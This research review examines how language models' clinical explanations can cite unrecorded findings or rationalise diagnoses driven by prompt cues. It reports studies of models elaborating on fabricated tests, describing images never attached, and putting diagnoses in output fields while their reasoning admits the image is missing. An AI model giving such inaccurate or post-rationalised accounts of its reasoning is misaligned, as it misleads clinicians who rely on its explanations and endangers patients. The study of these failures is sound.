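# How to tell evidence-based reasoning from primed confabulation in language models' clinical explanations

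## What makes a clinical explanation grounded

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Given a description of a patient, it can return a diagnosis and a paragraph of reasons, usually in fluent clinical prose. Those reasons can go wrong in two largely separate ways. They may include a finding that nobody recorded, or they may include only real findings when something else in the prompt, such as a colleague's guess, determined the diagnosis. Researchers in computing, psychology and psychiatry have studied parts of this problem under different names, and one small case is enough to compare those parts.

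### A chest-pain case

In an invented case, a 58-year-old has had two days of pleuritic chest pain (sharp pain that gets worse on breathing in). The heart rate is 104 beats a minute, the oxygen saturation is 94%, and the patient recently took a long flight. The record, meaning all the notes, results and images the model received about the patient, contains nothing else, so there is no D-dimer, ECG or imaging. The prompt adds that "the triage team suspects pulmonary embolism". The model answers pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in an artery of the lung, and cites the heart rate, the flight and "a raised D-dimer".

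A resting heart rate above 100 is fast for an adult, and pain or fever can cause it as easily as a clot. A finger clip estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen; 94% is a little low. D-dimer is a fragment left over when the body breaks down a clot. Infection, surgery, cancer and pregnancy also raise its level, so doctors mostly use a normal result to rule out a clot in lower-risk patients. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity and mainly helps to find or rule out a heart problem. Imaging, typically a CT scan with dye in the blood vessels, can show the clot itself.

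Pulmonary embolism is reasonable to suspect here, as are pneumonia and inflammation of the lining of the lung. A careful reply would probably name embolism as a possibility and ask for the missing tests. Citing "a raised D-dimer" wrongly implies that one of those tests has already been done.

The triage sentence is a cue, a part of the prompt that points towards an answer. Priming is the effect of a cue on the model's answer, explanation or stated confidence.

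### Where the words come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, and adds it to the text. Many models also write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. They generate this reasoning the same way, and no separate process reads the chart first and then reports what it found.

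The record affects those probabilities, often strongly. If the prompt contains "heart rate 104", "104" becomes a very likely continuation of "a heart rate of". But the triage sentence also affects them, and so does the training data, which presumably includes many accounts of pulmonary embolism that mention a raised D-dimer. Once the text contains "pulmonary embolism, supported by", the D-dimer is a natural continuation, whether or not anyone ran the test. No step in the loop checks the phrase against the record or blocks it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as next-token prediction without grounding or built-in fact-checking. Developers can add an external check, for instance by having the model retrieve and cite documents.

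If the model writes the diagnosis before the reasons, the written reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis, although the facts they cite may have. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the diagnosis, but the cue in the prompt can still influence both.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the incentives in training favor guessing over writing "no D-dimer available". They compare the model to a student in a hard exam. If a blank scores nothing and a guess sometimes scores, guessing gives a better expected score, and most of the tests on which developers compare models are marked this way. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two further explanations. One is a mathematical result that no computable model can be free of such errors over all possible inputs. Even if correct, this result doesn't show how often the errors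 occur in chest-pain cases. The other concerns training on human ratings. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, which is more directly relevant to a prompt containing a colleague's suspicion. However, larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false items, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right, so the guessing does not come from a complete lack of usable signals about uncertainty.

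### Two questions about each detail

A detail in an explanation, such as the flight in the chest-pain case, is supported if the record or a source the explanation cites contains or entails it. The detail drove the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Whether a detail is supported doesn't determine whether it drove the answer, so all four combinations are possible, including in the chest-pain case.

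| | The detail drove the answer | The detail did not drive the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the record** | The model cites the flight. With the flight deleted from the record, the answer changes to pneumonia. | The model cites the flight. With the flight deleted, the answer stays the same; with the triage sentence deleted, it changes to pneumonia. |
| **Not supported by the record** | "A raised D-dimer" appears in the chain of thought before the diagnosis. With the phrase cut out, the model continues to "possible embolism, needs a D-dimer". | The model gives the diagnosis, then adds "a raised D-dimer". With the phrase ruled out, the diagnosis is the same. |

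An explanation is grounded when its details belong in the top left cell. Faithfulness is a separate requirement, met when the explanation correctly reports what drove the answer. In the bottom left cell, the D-dimer did drive the diagnosis, so the explanation accurately reports a bad reason. The top right cell contains rationalisation, which justifies an answer that something else determined. An explanation can also be unfaithful because of what it omits. If the flight and the triage sentence contributed equally to the answer but the explanation mentions only the flight, it is misleading, even though the flight is a true detail that did matter.

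The case in the top right cell is hard to catch by checking the output against the chart. Suppose the model had cited only the heart rate and the flight. A nurse could confirm both and find nothing wrong. But if the prompt for the same patient says "the triage team suspects pneumonia" and the model then diagnoses pneumonia, citing the heart rate and the oxygen saturation, the cue determined which of the two diagnoses it gave, rather than the record. The answer may still be a good one. The triage team may have seen a swollen calf that never reached the notes, in which case its suspicion carries information and deserves some weight. The explanation is at fault because it presents the diagnosis as if it followed from the heart rate and the flight.

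The unsupported claim in the bottom row could still be true. If the patient does have an embolism, a D-dimer test would quite likely come back raised, as the model said. The claim would still be unsupported because the model had no test result and might have written the same words about a patient whose level was normal. A supported detail can also be wrong, for example if somebody typed 104 into the record for a heart rate of 84.

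The closest published work to this table concerns citations in retrieval-augmented generation, where software fetches documents and places them in the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates whether the cited document supports the statement from whether the model used the document. In the paper's example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have read the fact there, or it may have learned it in training and then attached a matching document, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases. The paper formally defines a faithful citation as one where the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. That is closer to what "grounded" means above. If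 "faithful" refers only to the causal part, a model that relied on a D-dimer result it had made up can be described as faithful but not grounded.

A model can cite a passage that supports its answer without having used that passage to produce it. Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness in this sense. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model and got lower figures. Their model first answers a question from five passages. They then add four words of its answer to the end of a passage it had not cited and run it again, leaving the originally cited passage in place. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved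 in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the web.

The gap from 57% is partly due to scoring. The original probe counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan dropped that filter after finding that the same words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nothing is planted, because the model wrote them in the first place. They also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, and the rate barely changed. They would probably have detected a shift of about seven percentage points, so that training is unlikely to have a large benefit, though it may have a small one.

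These are question-answering datasets, so extending their results to clinical explanations requires care. Training can teach a model who played the Joker, but not this patient's heart rate. However, the triage sentence can give the model the diagnosis before it reads the record, and the findings can then serve as the document that matches an answer it already has.

### Plausible is not the same as faithful

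In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating two terms from earlier work, plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a component trained on human-written explanations, which will learn to sound like a human explaining, though nothing guarantees that its explanations describe the model. A language model justifying a diagnosis is in much the same position because it learned from clinicians' writing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws the distinction more sharply and treats plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

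Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A doctor who reads "a raised D-dimer" in a model's explanation is in a similar position.

"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" advises against most of the tests a clinical reviewer would use by instinct. Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, because a reviewer who could already see how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Checking the model's answer doesn't help either, since a wrong diagnosis can have a faithful explanation. Even an improvement in users' own decisions is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and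 random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't show what the model had relied on.

The two questions in the table need different checks. A reader with the chart can judge whether it supports the explanation, but even an expert cannot tell by reading whether the flight drove the answer. That requires an intervention, such as removing the flight and running the case again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the same distinction and adds that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

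Removal tests can miss details that matter because they assume that parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. If the flight and the triage sentence would each have been enough to produce the answer, deleting only one changes nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that neither mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read loses information about the process, so some mismatch can always be found, and the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given kind of case. The cells of the table are also best read as matters of degree, since a detail can have a small influence on an answer.

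### Three meanings of "confabulation"

In psychiatry, confabulation means producing false memories, often to fill a gap, without recognising them as false or intending to deceive. Doctors see it in dementia, in Korsakoff's syndrome and after some brain injuries.

*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposes replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" when describing language models. A hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They make things up in ways that depend on learned patterns and context. The proposed term covers more or less any non-factual detail in a model's output, though Smith and colleagues concede that it is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination". De Boer and colleagues use the term similarly, but they consider a model that repeats an error from its training data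 to be misinformed rather than confabulating. They also note that leading questions make confabulation worse in both people and models. Their example for models is a request to explain why vaccines cause autism, which builds the falsehood into the question.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation much more narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in picking tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The definition deliberately excludes errors that a model makes consistently, whether from bad training data or from systematic failures of reasoning. This narrow definition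 makes it possible to measure confabulation with semantic entropy, which is based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary.

The narrow definition would miss too much in the chest-pain case. The triage sentence is the same in every run, so it may well lead the model to write "a raised D-dimer" every time, and the narrow definition doesn't count such a stable error as confabulation. Both the broad and the narrow definitions also require the claim to be false, so they would exclude a D-dimer that later turns out to be raised. From here on, a confabulation is therefore a detail or reason that the model presents as known although it comes neither from the record nor from checked knowledge, whether or not it is true or consistent across runs. As in psychiatry, the word implies no intent to deceive. The drawback of this definition is that nobody can identify a confabulation from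 the output alone, however many samples they draw, because they always need to compare it with the record or a source. The definition also covers the misinformed model that de Boer and colleagues leave out, if it states its misinformation as known.

### What people do when asked for reasons

Psychologists described the case in the top right cell of the table long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. In another study,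 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position unprompted. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people which of two faces was more attractive, then on some trials used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, and all forms of detection together came to no more than 26%. Independent raters found the reasons for the switched faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that were visible in the photograph they were handed but absent from the face they had chosen, so those features could not have been the reason for their choice.

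This evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though many of their own predictions about which influences would matter also failed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between homes or between films that differed on nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had counted. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. People were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the stocking study on philosophical grounds, arguing that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. The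 two sets of results may be compatible. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when an influence is noticeable and a plausible cause, and the size of a home is both, whereas the position of a stocking on a table is neither. By that standard, a doctor swayed by "the triage team suspects pulmonary embolism" should often be able to say so, and the human findings give no particular reason to expect the omission in the model's explanation.

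The mechanisms differ between people and language models. De Boer and colleagues place the likeness in behaviour, since both fill gaps and tend towards a coherent story, and point out that a language model has no episodic memory or executive control to break down. The experiments on people are more useful for their design than as an explanation of what models do. The experimenter changes something that might have caused the answer, then checks whether the stated reasons change too. This design works better with a model, because the experimenter can rerun the identical case without the triage sentence but can't make a student forget "ocean-moon".

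## How models elaborate on false details and missing images

The triage sentence in the chest-pain case suggests a diagnosis, while other cues imply that a finding exists. Suppose a doctor gives a model the same invented record and asks, "How does the D-dimer change your assessment?" The record contains no D-dimer result, but the question implies that there is one. In the text that models learn from, people who ask such a question usually have a result, so the model's reply is probably more likely to begin "The raised D-dimer makes" than "There is no D-dimer in these notes". The model may then add a level, a unit and a comment on the size of the clot.

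Linguists call what a question takes for granted its presupposition. Here the prompt presupposes a result, and the model accepts it and fills in the missing content in its explanation. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, do the same. According to *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a question that names a finding is strong statistical evidence in their training data that the finding is present. Most questions in the standard medical test sets are also about findings that are present, so a model that accepts the presupposition scores well on them.

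*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to the training objective, which never penalises a model for answering when the image is missing or wrong. The model therefore answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. When the researchers added training on invalid images, the rate of made-up answers to such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. The result fits their explanation, but training a model to decline would presumably reduce the behaviour whatever its cause. The trained models also declined to answer about some valid images.

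### False details planted in the record

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested how language models respond to false details in patient cases. They used 300 physician-checked vignettes (short written patient cases for teaching or testing), each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models answered in three settings: the default, with a cautionary prompt, and at a temperature of zero. The researchers counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail. There were 5,400 outputs, or 300 for each model in each setting.

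The average error rate was 66% without the cautionary prompt. Medical Economics (2025) gives a default range of 50% to 82.7%, with Distilled-DeepSeek the worst at over 80% and OpenAI's GPT-4o the best at 53%. Those figures don't quite agree, since the best model's rate should be the bottom of the range. The study's abstract gives 50% to 82% as the range across models and prompting methods, which doesn't fit GPT-4o's rate of 23% with the cautionary prompt. By either source's range, every model went along with the invented detail in at least half of the cases by default.

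Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Omar and colleagues found no significant improvement at zero, so randomness in picking tokens can't explain most of the errors. The most likely text often elaborates on the false detail. Short vignettes had slightly higher odds of an error than long ones, perhaps because the false detail makes up more of a short prompt.

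The cautionary prompt, which Medical Economics describes as one line long, lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. *New Model, Old Risks?*, a follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's, but in only 7.67% with a single mitigation prompt. A warning could hardly have helped so much if GPT-5 had lacked the knowledge to recognise a made-up test. Its default errors seem to come mainly from accepting what the user supplies.

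The drop may also have occurred because the prompt made models dismiss any unfamiliar test. Every vignette contained a fabrication, so a model that did this would get a perfect score. Medicine has many rare signs and new assays, and a warning that made models dismiss those too would do more harm than good. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports a similar side effect, the refusal of valid images. A fairer test of the cautionary prompt would mix fabricated details with genuine but obscure ones.

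These planted details also make it harder to check an explanation against the record. Suppose the chest-pain record included "Marlowe's sign positive", a sign made up for this example. If the model lists Marlowe's sign among its reasons, a nurse will find it in the chart, so the detail counts as supported. If the model also says the sign "indicates strain on the right side of the heart", that claim is a confabulation, and only someone who looks the sign up will catch it.

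A model can elaborate on a false detail without basing its answer on it. It could comment on Marlowe's sign at length and still diagnose embolism because of the flight. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* includes the comment that a single misleading phrase can produce a confident but entirely wrong answer. That may well be true, but a count of elaborations can't establish how often the final diagnosis changed. It also doesn't separate a harmless remark from an invented treatment, which is Allaf and Ozcan's (2026) objection to overall error rates in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They gave five language models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and graded the unsupported content by what would happen if a clinician acted on it.

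### Questions about images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to vision-language models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, skin lesions, licence plates and birds. When a question could be read as a general one, the researchers added "Answer based on the image."

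They call the result a mirage, meaning that the model describes an image it was never given and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an otherwise real task, because the input itself is imaginary and the rest of the conversation depends on it.

To count mirages, the researchers had GPT-5 flag every response that mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that GPT-5 didn't flag. This measure is rough because it leaves out hedged descriptions of an image that doesn't exist, such as "Possibly a rib fracture", and includes general answers about rib fractures that never claim to see one. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test.

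Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. When the researchers added an instruction that is common in evaluations of such models, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is another cue that an image exists, and that cue apparently had a stronger effect than the literal request to rely on visual evidence, which might have drawn attention to the lack of any.

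The fabricated answers are specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a left middle cerebral artery stroke on a non-existent brain scan. GPT-5 identified a non-existent tissue slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, each with suitable microscopic detail. Some answers are reassuring, which could be just as dangerous. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a radiology report in the usual format and concluded there was no acute abnormality.

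Asadi and colleagues sent their questions through the interfaces that software developers use. In the companies' chat products, the models detected the missing image more often, presumably because of extra safeguards, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment brought the mirages back at similar rates. Hospital software would normally use the developer interfaces, where an upload can fail without anyone noticing.

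### The skew towards disease

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested which diagnoses a model gives when it has no image. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times each for a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG, a pathology slide and a skin mole, changing only the random seed. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases clearly outnumbered them in total. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

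Asadi and colleagues see this as a systematic skew towards alarming interpretations under uncertainty. The prompt could account for part of it. A request for a "final diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose, and people seldom ask about a mole that doesn't worry them. The images in textbooks, case reports and test sets are also mostly abnormal, so a model that reproduces its training data will name diseases more often than a clinic would find them, even without a particular leaning towards alarm. Comparing Gemini's answers about missing images with its answers about a realistic mix of actual scans would help to distinguish this effect from a skew towards alarm. Whatever the cause, a made-up melanoma can lead to a biopsy for a patient whose upload has failed.

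### Good scores without the image

A model that describes images it never received can still answer questions about them correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models), using the same prompts with and without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them.

MicroVQA, for example, is a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Dividing 43.8 by 61.5 gives a mirage score of 71%. Each model's mirage score, averaged over the benchmarks, was between 70% and 80%. The scores varied more by benchmark, from 60% to 99% when averaged over the models, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

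GPT-5.1's score of 71% includes answers it could have got right by luck, so it isn't the share of the model's ability that doesn't depend on seeing. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right, which is a mirage score of 33% relative to GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Subtracting those 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. Guessing raises the score even more on yes-or-no questions, such as the 430 radiology questions that the researchers took from a benchmark called VQA-RAD. If a model got 75% of those right with images, tossing a coin would produce a mirage score of 67%. Part of the high scores on medical benchmarks may therefore reflect the number of options.

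Asadi and colleagues also report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their counts contain two exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 difficult medical questions, it got 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The counts come from the benchmark-cleaning procedure and may belong to a separate run. If so, results vary enough between runs to affect this comparison.

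Luck clearly doesn't explain all of this, though. The researchers took a small text-only model with three billion parameters and trained it on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from a large benchmark, ReXVQA, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the much larger vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison is weak evidence of skill at reading X-rays, but it does show that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options. The small model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a reader who judged them by how convincing they were would have assumed the model had seen an X-ray.

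### Telling the model that the image is missing

In the comparison most directly relevant to priming, GPT-5.1 answered questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro (a set of college-level questions) without images, under two kinds of prompt. In what Asadi and colleagues call mirage-mode, the prompt referred to the image as if it were there. In guess-mode, the researchers added that the image had been removed and asked the model to give its best guess and its reason. The model had the same useful information in both modes, yet its accuracy was lower in guess-mode on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage-mode for 23, higher in guess-mode for five, and equal for two.

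The wording that implies an image is the same for every question, so it gives no information about which option is correct. Even so, answers were better when the prompt falsely implied an image. Priming can evidently improve a model's answer while making its explanation worse.

Asadi and colleagues infer that models operate in two ways. When told that the image is missing, the model reasons cautiously from the text and from general knowledge about which answers are common. When the prompt implies that there is an image, the model constructs an account of what it shows, and in doing so uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it otherwise wouldn't. The researchers haven't identified the internal mechanism, and they say this interpretation needs testing.

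There are simpler explanations, because the two prompts differed in more than what they said about the image. Guess-mode also asked for a written reason, while the original instructions asked only for a choice of option, and that change alone can affect accuracy. The word "guess" might lead a model to spend less time reasoning before answering. If the model sometimes declined to choose an option in guess-mode and the scoring counted those replies as wrong, accuracy would fall without any change in what the model could work out.

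Memorization is another possible explanation. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, and they suspect that the models memorized published test questions during training. Adding a sentence that did not appear with those questions could make them harder to recall. However, both conditions named the benchmark, so the extra sentence would have to impair recall considerably despite that cue.

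Asking for a reason in both conditions and counting refusals separately would rule out some of these explanations. Until then, the idea that models have two operating modes is a reasonable hypothesis based on one model. The practical advice is safer than the hypothesis. A researcher who wants to know how far a benchmark depends on its images should remove them without telling the model, because asking for guesses may give too low an estimate. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) took this approach when images were missing.

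The experiment also leaves open whether the invented description affects the answer. Models in mirage-mode seldom mentioned textual shortcuts they might have used, and instead described an image from which the chosen answer would follow. The wording of the question may have already settled the answer, which would make the description a rationalisation. It is also possible that writing "a wedge-shaped shadow at the base of the right lung" made "pulmonary embolism" more likely as the next step, so that the description led to the answer. Asadi and colleagues lean towards this second possibility when they suggest that constructing the image gives the model access to further associations. Testing this would require deleting or altering the description and letting the model continue from there.

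### Removing the questions that models answer blind

If models can answer many of a benchmark's questions without the images, their scores are weak evidence of how well they interpret images. Asadi and colleagues propose a cleaning procedure called B-Clean. It first tests every model being compared on the whole benchmark without images and deletes each question that any of them answered correctly. The models then take the remaining questions with images. An optional step, which the researchers skipped, trains a text-only model on the benchmark and also deletes the questions it can answer.

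Applying this to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro removed between 74% and 77% of the questions. The table adds a calculation of how many questions would remain if the three models' correct answers without images were statistically independent.

| Benchmark | Correct without images (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro) | Would remain if independent | Actually remained |
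|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8%, 44.9%, 32.1% | 21% | 23% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9%, 49.2%, 37.9% | 18% | 26% |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9%, 49.6%, 44.6% | 15% | 25% |

A rule that deletes a question after a single correct answer will delete many questions that models answered by luck. If a benchmark has five-option questions whose text contains no clues to the answer, each of three models has a one-in-five chance of guessing any question correctly. The chance that all three miss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the rule would delete 49% of the questions even if all of them were sound.

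A fixed set of faulty questions probably doesn't explain the MicroVQA results. If every model could answer a quarter of the questions from the text alone and guessed at random on the rest, their average accuracy without images would be about what the researchers observed, but 38% of the questions would remain after B-Clean. Only 23% did. The models mostly succeeded on different questions, almost as if their successes were unrelated. Perhaps the text usually lets each model rule out two or three implausible options and choose among the others. Such questions still require the image, but B-Clean deletes most of them.

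The scores with images support this, because most of the evidence that GPT-5.1 used the images at all was in the questions that B-Clean removed. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images. Only 37 of those were among the 240 questions left after cleaning, so about 604 were among the 802 deleted questions. Without images, it answered 456 of the deleted questions correctly, so there were at least 148 that it got right only with the image.

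Keeping misleading questions makes a benchmark harder. Discarding lucky guesses by itself only makes it smaller, because models can guess luckily on easy and hard questions alike. Suppose a benchmark included the chest-pain patient, with the flight and the pleuritic pain in the text and a CT scan as the image. If the scan showed an embolism, most models would guess that from the history, and the question would be discarded. If it showed pneumonia, they would all guess wrong, and the question would stay. Across a whole benchmark, this leaves patients whose history suggests the wrong answer. A doctor who sensibly weighed the history together with the scan would also do worse on these cases.

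This may explain the oddest of the cleaned scores. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 23.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 22.1%. With 240 questions, a model guessing at random could score 15.4%, though not often. A model would also be expected to score below 20% if it still followed misleading text despite having the image, or if it ignored the image and mostly repeated its earlier wrong answers. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but Asadi and colleagues suspect something close to the last.

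On the other two benchmarks, the models evidently did use the images. The cleaned scores were 39% to 52% on MedXpertQA-MM and 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are not absolute measures and can only be used to compare the models used in the cleaning. They do treat the change in ranking on two of the three benchmarks as meaningful. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but the gaps between them after cleaning were 2.0 and 1.1 points on about 500 questions, which is too small a difference to show which model is better.

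A more selective version of the procedure would run each model without images several times and delete only the questions it answers correctly nearly every time. This would keep most of the questions that a model answered correctly by luck, but the misleading questions would also remain. Asadi and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image while a system is in use, which doesn't require deciding which questions are faulty.

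### What newer models do

The models in *Mirage* date from 2025. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) repeated the diagnosis experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in *Mirage*, Vohra told the models that one image was attached, and he asked about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole. The models had to fill in a form with fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning, and whether an image was present, but they could leave the diagnosis empty. Some prompts also included a sentence about the patient's age, race and sex. Vohra collected 100 responses for each combination, 11,700 in all.

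With no image and no description of the patient, the models mostly abstained, although his abstract states that frontier models do not abstain when the image is missing. Claude never gave a diagnosis. Gemini gave one about 6% of the time for the chest X-ray and less often for the other two images, and GPT-5.4 gave one 11% of the time for the chest X-ray and 19% for the mole. These rates are far below those in *Mirage*, perhaps partly because of newer training. But a form with an empty diagnosis field and a question about whether an image is present also makes it easier to give no diagnosis, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

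Adding one sentence about the patient could undo this caution. When the prompt included "I am a 65-year-old white man", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a missing picture of a mole. GPT-5.4 produced diagnoses for every combination of age, race, sex and type of image. For a 32-year-old Black man's missing chest X-ray, it gave a diagnosis 77% of the time, mainly sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a diagnosis in no more than 3% of responses for any patient description.

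Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, and that his experiment can't separate prejudice in the training data from accurate knowledge of these rates. Knowing the rates would justify mentioning melanoma as a possibility, but not diagnosing it from an image that nobody sent, since most moles are harmless even in older white men. Claude diagnosed melanoma 94 times when the wording was "skin mole", but refused all 100 times when Vohra changed it to "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 kept naming the same skin condition at about the same rate after the change. A hospital that tested Claude with only the second wording would have missed the false diagnoses.

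One of Claude's diagnoses for a missing chest X-ray read "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". Demographics are probably a faithful reason, since Claude made that diagnosis only when the prompt described a young Black patient. But the "classic pattern" was supposedly in an image that didn't exist.

Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of its 100 responses to that prompt and marked the image as present in all 100. In 62 of the 94, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still put melanoma in the diagnosis field. Vohra calls these responses hedged mirages. Someone reading the reasoning would count them as refusals, but software reading only the diagnosis field would record a melanoma diagnosis. *Mirage* would also have missed them, because it excluded any response that mentioned a missing image from its count.

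*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) similarly found that a model often noticed a missing image but answered anyway. When researchers replaced the images in 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination with a blank placeholder, the model remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only four to six. Some of the questions it answered may have been answerable from the text alone, in which case answering was reasonable as long as the explanation didn't cite the image.

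Hiding only the relevant part of an image has a similar effect. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masks the main lesion in 200 skin photographs. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When prompted to describe the picture before deciding, it declined to give a diagnosis in 72% of cases. In *Mirage*, by contrast, an instruction to rely on the visual evidence produced more mirages. The results may differ because MedGemma had a real photograph and could report that the lesion wasn't visible, whereas the models in *Mirage* had no image to check their descriptions against.

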